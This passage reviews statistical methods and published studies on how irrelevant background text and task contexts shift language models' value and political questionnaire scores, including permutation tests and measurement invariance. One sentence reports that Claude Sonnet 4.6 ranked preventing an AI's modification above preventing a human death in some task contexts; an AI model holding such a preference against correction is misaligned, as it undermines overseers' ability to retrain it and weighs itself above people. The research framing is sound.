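Similar factors appear in real studies. Didenko and colleagues calculate that treating their 30 runs per scenario as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating standard errors from the average for each question, not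 from every answer. Likewise, when a study uses several background texts, standard errors should be calculated from the average for each text.

In the invented study, $t$ would stay at about 1.1 even with unlimited runs per text, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from variation between texts. If the researcher had instead spread the 200 runs over 100 texts with two runs each, the same difference would give a $t$ of about 3.2.

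Repeated runs of one text can therefore only support a claim about that text. Even if they show conclusively that one paragraph about a procession raises the tradition score, they can't show that information about processions does so in general.

Matching the texts can reduce the number needed. Suppose each procession text has a gravel partner with the same sentence structure, and the effects of their incidental details have a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting one partner's score from the other's then cancels much of the variation. With ten pairs, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.063 and $t$ rises to 2.4, just enough for significance at the 5% level.

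### A model with texts and wordings

Researchers should vary the wording of the question and instructions as well as the background text, since Röttger and colleagues found that wording alone could move the results. A mixed model is a regression that handles several sources of variation at once. For one value, it can take this form:

$$c_{jkr} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_j + u_j + w_k + s_k x_j + e_{jkr}$$

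- $c_{jkr}$ is the centred score in run $r$, with background text $j$ and question wording $k$
- $x_j$ is 1 for a procession text and 0 for a gravel text, so $\beta_1$ is the average shift
- $u_j$ is the effect of the text's incidental details
- $w_k$ is the effect of the wording in every condition
- $s_k$ is how much the wording changes the shift itself
- $e_{jkr}$ is the remaining variation between runs

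The model treats $u$, $w$ and $s$ as random effects, which means it treats the texts and wordings as samples from a larger set and estimates how much their effects vary. This suits a claim about procession texts in general, under any reasonable wording of the questions. Schwartz's questionnaire defines the score by a fixed set of portraits, so the model need not treat the portraits as a sample unless the claim extends to other portraits.

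If every wording appears in both conditions, comparing the conditions cancels $w_k$ but not $s_k$. The term $s_k$ is easy to leave out, but a researcher who does so may be too confident that the shift would hold under a new wording.

Two or three wordings are too few to estimate $s_k$ well, so it is better to report the shift separately for each one. Using a small number of texts can also raise the false positive rate. Didenko and colleagues cite a common recommendation of about 50 groups for one family of corrected standard errors, and warn that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 5% level can give false positives 8–12% of the time.

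A permutation test relies less on such approximations. The researcher shuffles the labels "procession" and "gravel" among the 20 texts, recalculates the difference each time and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed one. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 texts into two groups of ten, so the test can give finely graded p-values. All runs of a text have to keep the same label, because shuffling labels among individual runs would bring back the error in the first calculation.

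### A test for results that depend on wording

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show that standard tests can fail badly when a prompt's wording affects the answers. In their surveys, a model plays many shoppers, each with a short profile that includes details such as age and occupation. The model reads a customer's remark about wanting sneakers or boots, then answers yes or no to whether the shopper would be interested too. Each remark comes in several wordings with the same meaning.

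For each shopper, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the chances of a yes for the two products, averaged over the wordings. The null hypothesis is that the average difference across the population of shoppers is zero:

$$H_0: \mathbb{E}[\delta_i] = 0$$

A common choice, the sign test, counts how many shoppers lean towards sneakers and compares the count with what coin tosses would give. The test assumes the shoppers are independent, but they all read the same wordings. If one remark about sneakers happens to sound appealing, it can push all 50 shoppers in the same direction, and the sign test treats this as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

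Helm and Priebe's alternative makes the wording the unit of analysis. It works as follows.

1. For each wording $j$, calculate the difference between the two messages, averaged over all shoppers and repeats. Call it $\hat d_j$.
2. Average these differences over the $M$ wordings to get $T$.
3. Randomly give each $\hat d_j$ a plus or minus sign, as if the labels of the two messages had been swapped for some wordings, and calculate the average again.
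4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as $T$.

If the messages don't differ, swapping their labels should make no systematic difference, so $T$ should look like a typical result of the random signs.

To measure false positives, Helm and Priebe split 50 wordings of the sneaker remark into two halves and tested for a difference between them. Both halves expressed the same remark, so any significant difference was an error. They also measured power, the chance of finding a difference between sneakers and boots. The table gives results for 50 shoppers and leaves out the three smallest Qwen models, which almost always answered yes. The target false positive rate is 5%.

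| Model | False positives, sign test | False positives, new test | Power, 5 wordings × 20 repeats | Power, 20 wordings × 5 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 56% | 5% | 11% | 35% |
| Mistral 8B | 56% | 8% | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 59% | 5% | 49% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 53% | 7% | 17% | 57% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 71% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 71% | 5% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 4% | 29% | 90% |

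The false positives come from runs with ten wordings and five repeats. The sign test gave a false positive more than half the time, while the new test's false positive rate stayed near its target. Both power columns use the same number of answers, and using more wordings rather than more repeats raised power for every model in the table, in some cases by a large amount.

The explanation needs correcting because Helm and Priebe's equations give both messages the same wording effects. These would cancel in the difference, so they can't explain why the sign test failed. In the sneaker experiment, however, the two halves had different wordings, and their effects did not cancel. A value study has the same problem when each condition has its own background texts.

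A researcher can use the test in a value study by replacing the wordings with matched pairs of background texts, and the share of yes answers with the centred score. Suppose six pairs of procession and gravel texts give tradition differences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, with an average of 0.2. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign signs to the six differences, and 6 of them give an average at least 0.2 away from zero, so the p-value is 6/64, or about 0.09.

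With so few pairs, the researcher can list every pattern instead of drawing them at random. Five pairs have 32 patterns, and at least two of them, the observed one and its mirror image, are always as extreme as the result. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the shift, so the significant results that Helm and Priebe report with five wordings must depend on chance in the random draws. Reaching significance at the 5% level takes at least six pairs, and adding runs or personas doesn't lower that number.

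The test supports a conclusion only about the model that answered. In Helm and Priebe's data, Mistral 8B preferred sneakers and Qwen 3 8B preferred boots, so a shift found in one model needs to be tested for separately in another.

### Testing many values

Schwartz's questionnaire yields scores for ten or nineteen values, and testing each one adds a chance of a false positive. If there is no real shift and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 40% with ten tests and 62% with nineteen.

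The simplest protection is to name one value in advance, such as tradition, and treat the rest as exploratory. If all the values matter equally, researchers can use Holm's method instead. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of values, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. The sign-flipping test then needs more text pairs. Ten values require at least nine pairs, because the smallest possible p-value with eight is 2/256, and ten times that is about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

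Shao and colleagues used a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. This correction suits a broad search for shifts better than a claim about one particular value.

Centred scores also depend on one another, because when one rises, some others must fall. A rise in tradition and a fall in stimulation therefore aren't two independent confirmations of a shift. A permutation test can account for this by flipping the signs of all value differences in a text pair together and recording the largest standardised difference each time. A value counts as shifted if its observed standardised difference is larger than 95% of those maximums.

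### Claiming that nothing changed

The invented study with ten texts per condition gave a $t$ of 1.1, which isn't significant. This doesn't show that the procession texts had no effect, because the interval includes shifts as large as 0.44. Any study can produce a non-significant result if it uses too few texts.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a shift large enough to matter, and checks whether the data reject it. The researcher decides in advance how large a shift must be to matter, say 0.2 in either direction. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against a shift of +0.2 or more and one against a shift of −0.2 or less. Both are significant at the 5% level if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. In the invented study, the 90% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.39, so the data support neither a shift nor the absence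 of one large enough to matter.

The limit needs a reason, and could be based on the gap between neighbouring values in the baseline profile. If tradition scores 0.4 below security, a shift of 0.2 would not change their order. Choosing the limit after seeing the data would make the test meaningless, because almost any result counts as equivalent to zero if the limit is wide enough.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. It also resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. A value study could run the null test by repeatedly splitting the gravel texts into random halves and running the full analysis on each split. If far more than 5% of the splits come out significant, the analysis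 underestimates the noise, and its intervals are also too narrow for an equivalence test.

Showing that nothing changed usually takes more data than researchers expect. If there were no true shift and the variation were the same as in the invented study, an equivalence test with a limit of 0.2 would need about 40 unmatched texts per condition to show equivalence 80% of the time.

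## What background text has been found to do

Most published experiments on background text, like the gospel and jazz comparison, used a single text for each topic, so their results are about those texts. The backgrounds vary a lot between studies, from an encyclopedia entry on sinks to a task of writing a Reddit post.

### Music, chess and C++

Kovač and colleagues used the gospel and jazz paragraphs in one of several experiments on GPT-3.5 in 2023, along with paragraphs on classical music, heavy metal, hip-hop and reggae. In a second experiment, before answering the questions, the model had a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke with GPT-4, which played a human user. In a third, the researchers presented the questions as a chat, a configuration file, Python, C++ or LaTeX. In all three, the model answered every portrait separately and always gave its most probable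 option.

Kovač and colleagues tested each of Schwartz's ten values separately and corrected for the number of tests. All ten differed significantly between conversation topics and between formats, and all but power differed significantly between genres. They call this the unexpected perspective shift effect, in which a change of context that seems unrelated to values changes the values a model expresses in ways that are hard to predict.

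Some of these shifts are easier to explain than others. The model scored higher on achievement and lower on benevolence after a conversation about a joke than after one about a poem, which few people would have guessed. It also scored higher on tradition after a paragraph about gospel, but gospel is religious music, so that paragraph is closer to topical information than to inert text.

### Three kinds of stability

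A statistically significant shift may still be small. Kovač and colleagues judged the size of shifts using three measures from research on how people's values change over time. For these measures, a researcher fills in a grid, with one row per respondent and one column per value, once under each of two conditions.

Mean-level change compares the average of one column in the two grids. Cohen's $d$ expresses the difference in standard deviations:

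$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the average scores on one value in the two conditions, and $s$ is the standard deviation between respondents, pooled over both.

Rank-order stability is the correlation between a column in one grid and the same column in the other. It is high if the respondents who care most about tradition in one condition also care most about it in the other. If half the respondents become more traditional and the other half become less so by the same amount, $d$ is zero but the rank-order correlation falls.

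Within-person stability, which psychologists call ipsative stability, is the correlation between a respondent's row in one grid and the same row in the other. It is high if the respondent's values keep their relative positions. Adding half a point to every rating doesn't affect it, so it comes closest to measuring whether a value profile has changed.

Kovač and colleagues compared their results for GPT-3.5 with published figures for people. Some of these figures came from studies that followed children for up to two years, young adults for eight years, and Swedish soldiers through six months in Afghanistan. The rest came from two experiments that tried to change people's values with a film or a text.

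| Measure | People | Conversations | Formats | Genre paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mean-level change ($d$) | 0.53 | Above 3 | 5.86 | 2.89 |
| Average rank-order correlation | 0.57 to 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Average within-person correlation | 0.59 to 0.83 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.92 |

The researchers conclude that trivial changes of context often shift the model's values more than years of growing up or a tour of duty shift a person's. The first two rows are poor evidence for this, because the model's 50 respondents are 50 orderings of the answer options. The standard deviation $s$ is large in a human sample because people value different things, but it can be tiny across orderings, which change only where the options appear. If the score for tradition rose by 0.3 points, $d$ would be 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.0 between people, but 3 with a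 standard deviation of 0.1 between orderings.

The rank-order figures are even harder to interpret. A high correlation would reflect a consistent option-order bias rather than a stable value, because it would mean that the same orderings of the answer options produced high tradition scores in every context.

Background text seems to have a milder effect when judged by the within-person correlations, which are a fairer comparison. The model's profiles after any two genre paragraphs correlated at 0.77 or more. The children's profiles correlated at 0.83 over three months, and the soldiers' at 0.75 over their tour. The lowest correlation, 0.05, was between the chat and C++ formats, where the researchers changed the form of the question and put no new information before it.

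The choice of measure also affects which model looks stable. Kovač and colleagues compared six models across the text formats. Zephyr 7B had the second-smallest average $d$, at 0.43, but the lowest within-person correlation, at 0.13. This is probably because its answers varied so much with option order that $s$ was large, which kept $d$ small even though the profile was poorly preserved across formats. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore mislead.

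### Conversations with 21 models

The same group then tested more models in *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), giving the 40-portrait questionnaire to 21 models from six families after short conversations on the same five topics. Each model talked with a second copy of itself, which played the human user.

Without a persona, the average within-person correlation between topics was 0.84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and 0.73 for Qwen 72B. It was 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and only 0.17 for the base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. Every model with such training had a more stable profile than its base version. A chat about chess or grammar can evidently change one model's profile much more than another's. Part of the difference between models may come from the conversations, since each model wrote its own.

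The researchers also measured rank-order stability while the models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real-world personas. These suit the measure better than the earlier respondents because they ought to differ in their values. Mixtral was again the most stable, with correlations of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real-world personas. The two GPT-3.5 versions reached only 0.15 and 0.20 for the Tolkien characters. Stability fell further as the conversations grew longer.

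These correlations are low, but random option orders and sampling also lower them. A researcher would need to know how well two runs on the same topic agree before attributing the low correlations to the topic. If two separate chats about chess also gave a correlation of 0.45, changing the topic to grammar would have had almost no effect.

### Paragraphs about tables and sinks

Music genres have cultural associations, so text about them may not be neutral. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) added to prompts the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on six household objects (a table, chair, bottle, cup, plate and sink). They also used the six genres from the GPT-3.5 experiments and, for comparison, paragraphs on six US presidents.

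Each user message began with one of the paragraphs, followed by one of the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. The model replied in its own words, and a second model classified how far the reply agreed with the proposition. One of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and chose the same label as the second model in 91% of cases. The researchers combined ten wordings of the question with four instructions pressing for a clear answer, which gave 40 pairs of economic and social scores per paragraph.

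D'Avenia and Basile's main results are for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal mechanism removed, which they used because the original took no clear position in about 35% of its replies. Four of the six object paragraphs moved the modified model's economic score significantly to the right, by 0.9 to 1.2 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The paragraph on Donald Trump moved it by 5.3 points. Scores across the ten question wordings had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a paragraph about a cup had roughly as much influence as rewording the question. In Mistral 7B, with or without its refusal mechanism, no object paragraph had a significant effect on the economic score.

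Those shifts all use the prompt without a paragraph as the baseline. The genre paragraphs also need a baseline of inert text, which the object paragraphs can provide. The table gives the economic shifts from the bare prompt, and then the difference between each genre and the average of the six objects.

| Model | Objects, average | Reggae | Hip-hop | Reggae minus objects | Hip-hop minus objects |
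|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 0.90 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −1.06 | −0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.42 | 0.29 | 0.62 | −1.13 | −0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.19 | −1.27 | −1.15 | −1.08 | −0.96 |
| Mistral 7B, refusals removed | −0.01 | −1.35 | −0.99 | −1.34 | −0.98 |

Compared with the bare prompt, the reggae paragraph seems to have no effect on the Llama models and to move the Mistral models well to the left. Compared with the paragraphs about objects, it moves all four models to the left by a similar amount. The two comparisons differ because adding any encyclopedia paragraph affected the models differently, while the subject of reggae had largely the same additional effect on each.

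This pattern is only suggestive. It is clearest for reggae and hip-hop and less consistent for gospel and classical music. Each genre is represented by only one paragraph, the four models are two models and their modified copies, and the original Llama's refusals make its scores less reliable. The tests probably also overstate statistical significance, because they rely on a regression in which a paragraph has the same effect under every wording of the question.

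Some replies suggest how an irrelevant paragraph can affect the answers. One compared the purpose of a sink to that of an economic system, and another began "As a sink". After the heavy metal paragraph, the model sometimes answered as a metalhead. D'Avenia and Basile counted replies that contained "As a" followed by something other than a neutral assistant. Such phrases appeared in about 60% of replies without any paragraph, 54–65% after the objects and 73–84% after the genres. The rate was around 90% or higher after five of the six presidents but only 53% after Trump, even though the Trump paragraph had by far the largest effect. One reply after that paragraph opened with "Folks, let me tell you", so counting "As a" misses some impersonation.

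### Neutral text as training data

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also report in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that neutral text can shift political scores, but they never put the text in the prompt. They used it to fine-tune (further train) four small models. Of their eight datasets, four were political and the other four contained film reviews, general conversations, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers.

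Each of the four models had an economic and a social score for each dataset. Training on neutral data significantly shifted 26 of 32 scores, and training on political data significantly shifted 24 of 32. In Llama 3 8B, training on mathematics problems moved the economic score by 3.2 points, while training on political questions and answers moved it by 0.4.

The statistics somewhat overstate the certainty. Kamal and colleagues scored each trained model up to 80 times, using ten question wordings and eight combinations of settings such as temperature. They found that the settings hardly affected the scores, so the 80 results carry little more information than ten. A shift of 3.2 points is still hard to dismiss. The experiment is a warning against comparing a model's scores before and after an update, but it doesn't show how a page of formulae in the prompt would affect them, because fine-tuning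 changes the model's parameters and a prompt does not.

### Would people shift?

According to the abstract of the fine-tuning study, people do not change their answers to such tests after exposure to neutral text like mathematical formulae. The main text reports no human data and cites no human study to support this claim. Kovač and colleagues similarly expect that a random conversation should not drastically influence most people's answers about values.

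The five human studies in the GPT-3.5 paper don't settle the matter either, because none of them gave people an irrelevant paragraph and compared their answers with those of people who had read nothing. Three followed people over time and used no text. The other two used material meant to change values, and it did. Benevolence rose by 0.53 standard deviations in students who read that people are kinder than most of us realise and that helping others benefits the helper. Conformity fell by 0.52 standard deviations in adolescents who watched a film about adventure and nature.

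The children whose profiles correlated at 0.83 over three months must have read and talked about different things before the two sessions. If that could overturn a child's profile, the correlation would have been much lower. This is some indirect evidence that a paragraph about jazz would not rearrange a person's values. But a shift of 0.1 or 0.2 points could easily go unnoticed in the variation between sessions. Survey researchers have also known for decades that the wording of a question and the questions before it can change people's answers.

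A researcher who wants to claim that a model is less stable than a person should collect data from people by randomly assigning them to read the procession text, the gravel text or nothing before they fill in the same questionnaire.

### Writing a news article or a Reddit post

In the largest experiment on task contexts, Trhlik and colleagues asked five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two options rather than fill in a questionnaire. The models made more than 1.2 million choices in all. Each question appeared on its own and within each of the four writing tasks, from news article to vlog script.

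In the first experiment, each choice was between two countries from a set of 15. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two had more objective answers, such as which has a higher life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and question, for a total of 300 tests. The choices differed significantly in 111 of them, or 37%. Chance alone would produce about 15 significant differences at a 5% threshold without a correction for multiple testing.

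For Llama 3.3 70B, Trhlik and colleagues ran the same test on two changes that should not matter.

| What changed | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Task context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The temperature result is what chance would produce, and three significant paraphrase tests are not clearly more than the one or two expected by chance. Task context has a much larger effect than either temperature or paraphrasing. These results also make it less of a concern that each task appeared in only one standard wording, at least for this model.

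However, the effect can't all be a change in taste or values. Across the five models, 31% of the tests on the two objective questions were significant, compared with 40% for the questions of taste. A model that picks a different country on the life expectancy question when it writes a vlog has not changed its values. Less careful reasoning or a guess about what suits the format may explain that change, and also some of the shift on the other questions.

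### Same order, different exchange rates

The second experiment replaced countries with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in various regions, sums of money, animals saved, a nuclear war and the AI's own shutdown. From the choices, Trhlik and colleagues estimated a utility for each outcome in each context with a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

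Here $\mu$ is an outcome's utility, $\sigma$ is how much its appeal varies from one choice to the next, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. The more the two utilities differ, the more reliably the model picks the outcome with the higher one. The researchers fixed the utility of "no change" at zero in every context so that they could compare utilities across contexts.

The rankings of the 50 outcomes were highly correlated between contexts (0.96 on average across pairs), but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The exchange rate between two outcomes, $|\mu_A/\mu_B|$, was typically 2.47 times as large in the context where it was highest as in the one where it was lowest.

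These results are compatible because a rank correlation over a long and varied list is insensitive to local changes. Spearman's formula for $n$ outcomes, where $d_i$ is the number of places outcome $i$ moves, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If all 50 outcomes move four places, the squared rank changes sum to 50 × 16 = 800, and $\rho$ is 1 − 4,800/124,950, or about 0.96. The list runs from curing a disease to nuclear war, and no task puts these two in the wrong order. But moving four places can still reorder the outcomes within a group. In Qwen3 30B, the correlation between two contexts' rankings of the seven world regions in which a death might be averted was as low as 0.42.

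The exchange rate between two outcomes can change even when their ranking doesn't. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 2.0 and 1.0 when the background is a news article, and 2.5 and 0.5 when it is a Reddit post. The first outcome ranks higher in both cases, but it is worth twice as much as the second with the news article and five times as much with the Reddit post.

The 2.47 is the average of five models' medians, which range from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It exaggerates the typical difference between contexts because it compares the highest and lowest of five. When only two contexts are compared at a time, the figure is 1.55. Ratios also become erratic when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. Sampling noise would push the figure above 1 even if context had no effect, so it should be compared with the same calculation on five batches of choices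 from a single context.

Some of the changes would matter to anyone who relied on the rankings. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one death when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

These results can't be used to estimate a shift on Schwartz's questionnaire. The models chose between outcomes, usually after writing out some reasoning for the task, and were not asked to describe themselves in response to portraits. A choice made for a Reddit post may reflect what would be popular on Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers about the user's expectations. When they had nine models write free texts and scored these for personality and emotion, the differences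 were also small, with a median of 0.3 percentage points.

### The bare question as an outlier

When the prompt set no task, the models' choices were unusual, as was their reasoning. In the country experiment, all five models favoured the Global North more in this neutral condition than on average across the contexts, and favoured the Global South more than average in the vlog context. An audit that uses only bare questions would therefore report a stronger northern bias than the same model shows in most of these tasks.

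In the utility experiment, the Reddit post differed most from the other contexts, with outcomes moving by an average of 3.0 places. The neutral condition (the bare question) came second at 2.7 places, and news, school and vlog each averaged about 2.3. News articles differed less from vlog scripts (2.0 places) than from the neutral condition (2.2), even though vlog scripts are informal and in the first person.

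A study that compares each task only with the bare question will therefore tend to find larger shifts than one that compares the tasks with each other.

### When unrelated text made no difference

The strongest evidence for stable preferences comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), whose work Trhlik and colleagues summarise and partly repeat. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and fitted the same kind of utilities. The choices formed a coherent system, more so in larger models. They stayed coherent when the questions were translated into seven languages, reworded, given new option labels or preceded by unrelated text. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which a paragraph on jazz or a cup changed the scores.

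One possible explanation is the response format. A general tendency to agree more or use higher numbers changes answers on a rating scale, but it cancels out in a choice between two outcomes because the model can pick only one. A paragraph that makes a model slightly more agreeable could therefore shift its Political Compass score without changing its pairwise choices. Format can't explain everything, though, since the object paragraphs affected Llama but not Mistral in the same format. Whether the model reasons before answering seems to matter less, since Trhlik and colleagues found the same general patterns when they repeated both of their experiments with one-word answers.

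Newer models might also be less affected by irrelevant text, since its clearest effects come from GPT-3.5 and from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. For task contexts, however, the trend is the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models in the country experiment, with 33 significant tests out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. Trhlik and colleagues also cite Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's pairwise preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how. A capable model may be good both at ignoring an irrelevant paragraph about sinks and at adapting to a job, in which case sensitivity to irrelevant text and sensitivity to task context are separate properties.

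That makes the kind of context the most plausible explanation of the three. Unrelated text gives a model no reason to choose differently, whereas a task indicates how the answer will be used. But the evidence for this comes from comparing separate studies, which used different models and different lists of outcomes, and the five contexts in the task experiment did not include unrelated text. The findings may also disagree less than they seem to. With a correlation of 0.96, the overall ranking in the task experiment would count as robust, and the task contexts made a large difference only within groups of similar outcomes and in the exchange rates.

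A direct test would compare both kinds of background in one experiment. The same current models would answer Schwartz's portraits after each of a dozen object paragraphs, a dozen topical paragraphs and several wordings of each task, with the object paragraphs as the baseline. If the centred scores hardly differ across the object paragraphs but change with the task, the kind of context explains the conflict. If the scores also differ across the object paragraphs, the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found probably depends on asking for choices instead of ratings.

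## Testing whether the questionnaire measures the same thing in every condition

A shift in the scores is evidence of a change in values only if the portraits kept their meaning. Psychologists who compare countries have to check this too, because a translated portrait may not mean quite what the original did. Their usual tests use a factor model.

### The factor model

A factor model treats each rating as a noisy sign of a value that nobody can observe directly. For portrait $i$, it is

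$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

- $x_i$ is the rating of the portrait
- $\eta$ is the respondent's underlying value
- $\lambda_i$, the loading, is the number of points by which the rating rises when $\eta$ rises by one unit
- $\tau_i$, the intercept, is the average rating of respondents whose $\eta$ is zero
- $\varepsilon_i$, the error, is everything else that affects the rating, including chance

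The underlying value has no natural units. Researchers commonly set its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in one condition, such as the baseline, and measure the other conditions on that scale.

The examples below use societal security, one of the nineteen values in the revised Schwartz questionnaire. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* examines a version that measures this value with three portraits. They describe someone who wants the country to protect itself against all threats, someone who wants a strong state that can defend its citizens, and someone who cares about order and stability. Suppose the portrait about threats has an intercept of 4.2 and a loading of 0.8 at baseline. Respondents with an average concern for security would then rate it 4.2 on average, and those one standard deviation higher would rate it 5.0 on average.

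Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general definition of measurement invariance that comes from the psychometrician William Meredith. With $F$ for the distribution of ratings and $g$ for the group or condition,

$$F(x \mid \eta, g) = F(x \mid \eta)$$

Once we know how much a respondent values security ($\eta$), knowing which text came before the questions doesn't help us predict the ratings any better. Under this definition, a text can still change the ratings by changing $\eta$.

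### Four levels of invariance

Researchers test the definition in stages, making more parts of the model equal across conditions each time.

| Level | What is equal in every condition | What a researcher can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which portraits belong to which value | Whether the same values are distinguishable |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the value varies with something else |
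| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The average level of the value |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Also the spread and correlations of the raw scores |

Most claims about prompts are that a value is higher on average after one text than after another, and these need scalar invariance. Metric invariance is enough for a claim about a slope, for example that tradition scores rise with the age of the custom in the text, and rise more steeply in a news task than in a vlog task. Strict invariance matters when a study compares how consistent the ratings are, because otherwise extra noise in one condition would look like larger differences between respondents.

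### A text that moves one portrait

In an invented example, a text about border defence raises the intercept of the threat portrait by 0.9, perhaps because the portrait now seems to be about the border. The underlying value stays the same. The last column shows what the ratings would be if a real increase in the value had raised the average by the same amount.

| Portrait | Baseline | After the border text | If the value had risen by 0.375 |
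|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against threats | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Strong state | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Order and stability | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The average rises by 0.3 either way, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the societal security score alone. A real increase raises the scores on all three portraits in proportion to their loadings, which are all 0.8 here, while the border text raises the score on only one.

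Centring doesn't solve this. An increase of 0.9 on one of the 57 portraits raises the overall average by less than 0.02, so the centred score for societal security still rises by about 0.28. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) reports a median profile across the groups in which societal security ranks seventh of the nineteen values. An increase of 0.28 would move it to third.

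The respondent may really care more about defending the border, which is one aspect of security, but that would be a result about national defence. A claim about societal security as a whole requires the answers to the other two portraits to shift as well.

### A loading that falls

A text can also change how much a portrait's rating changes with the value. Suppose that, in a task that calls for neutral writing, the threat portrait's loading falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its intercept stays the same, and the value rises by 0.5 above the baseline average. With the old loading, the rating would have risen by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, but it now rises by only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A researcher who assumed equal loadings would conclude from this portrait that the value had risen by only 0.25, half the true amount.

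For some respondents, the rating even falls when the value rises. A respondent who starts one unit above average on the value rates the portrait 0.8 above its intercept at baseline. After the same increase of 0.5 in the value, the rating is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 above the intercept, a fall of 0.2. In a study with many personas, the most security-minded ones would seem to have become less security-minded.

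This failure shows up in the correlations between the portraits. If the other two portraits keep their loadings, the threat portrait's covariance with each of them falls by half.

### Running the test

The standard procedure fits a series of statistical models to the data from all conditions at once. It uses raw ratings because centring changes how the portraits correlate. It also needs ratings that vary between respondents. When one language model gives all the answers, the source of that variation is a separate problem.

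1. Fit a configural model, with separate loadings, intercepts and error variances for each condition. If it fits badly, the portraits don't form the expected values in at least one condition, and there is no point in comparing scores.
2. Make the loadings equal across conditions, fit the model again and check how much worse the fit is.
3. If the loss is small, make the intercepts equal as well and check again. A claim about averages needs this step to succeed.
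4. If the fit worsens too much at either step, find the portraits responsible.
5. Let those portraits have their own loadings or intercepts in each condition, or drop them, and estimate the shift again.
6. Report the shift with and without the change.

In the border example, the difference in societal security is 0.3 with all three portraits and zero without the threat portrait. The report should give both numbers and identify the portrait that accounts for the difference. If the difference had only dropped to 0.25, the failing portrait would hardly affect the conclusion.

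Step 1 has to be tested on more than one value at a time. The three portraits for a single value supply nine statistics (three averages, three variances and three covariances), and the model has nine parameters to estimate (three loadings, three intercepts and three error variances), so it fits perfectly whatever the data are. For this reason, *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* could not test configural invariance for each of the nineteen values separately. Schwartz and Cieciuch instead fitted one model to each group of neighbouring values, such as the conservation values, which have 18 portraits.

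For step 4, *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) describes the modification index, which estimates how much better the model would fit if one constraint were lifted. The researcher lifts the constraint with the largest index, refits the model and repeats until the fit is acceptable.

This search can pick up chance patterns. Choosing the failing portraits and estimating the shift from the same answers will make the usual intervals too narrow. One precaution is to split the text pairs, using one half to find the failing portraits and the other to estimate the shift.

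Dropping a portrait leaves a simple score that readers can check, while freeing its intercept keeps its information about how respondents differ. Dropping a portrait also changes what the scale measures. Without the threat portrait, the societal security scale covers only a strong state and an orderly society, and the report should say so.

### How much loss of fit is too much

The basic measure of fit is the chi-square statistic, which grows with the gap between the statistical model and the data. It also grows with sample size, so in a large sample even trivial differences between conditions become statistically significant. This is a particular problem here because it is easy to collect a large sample by running a language model many times.

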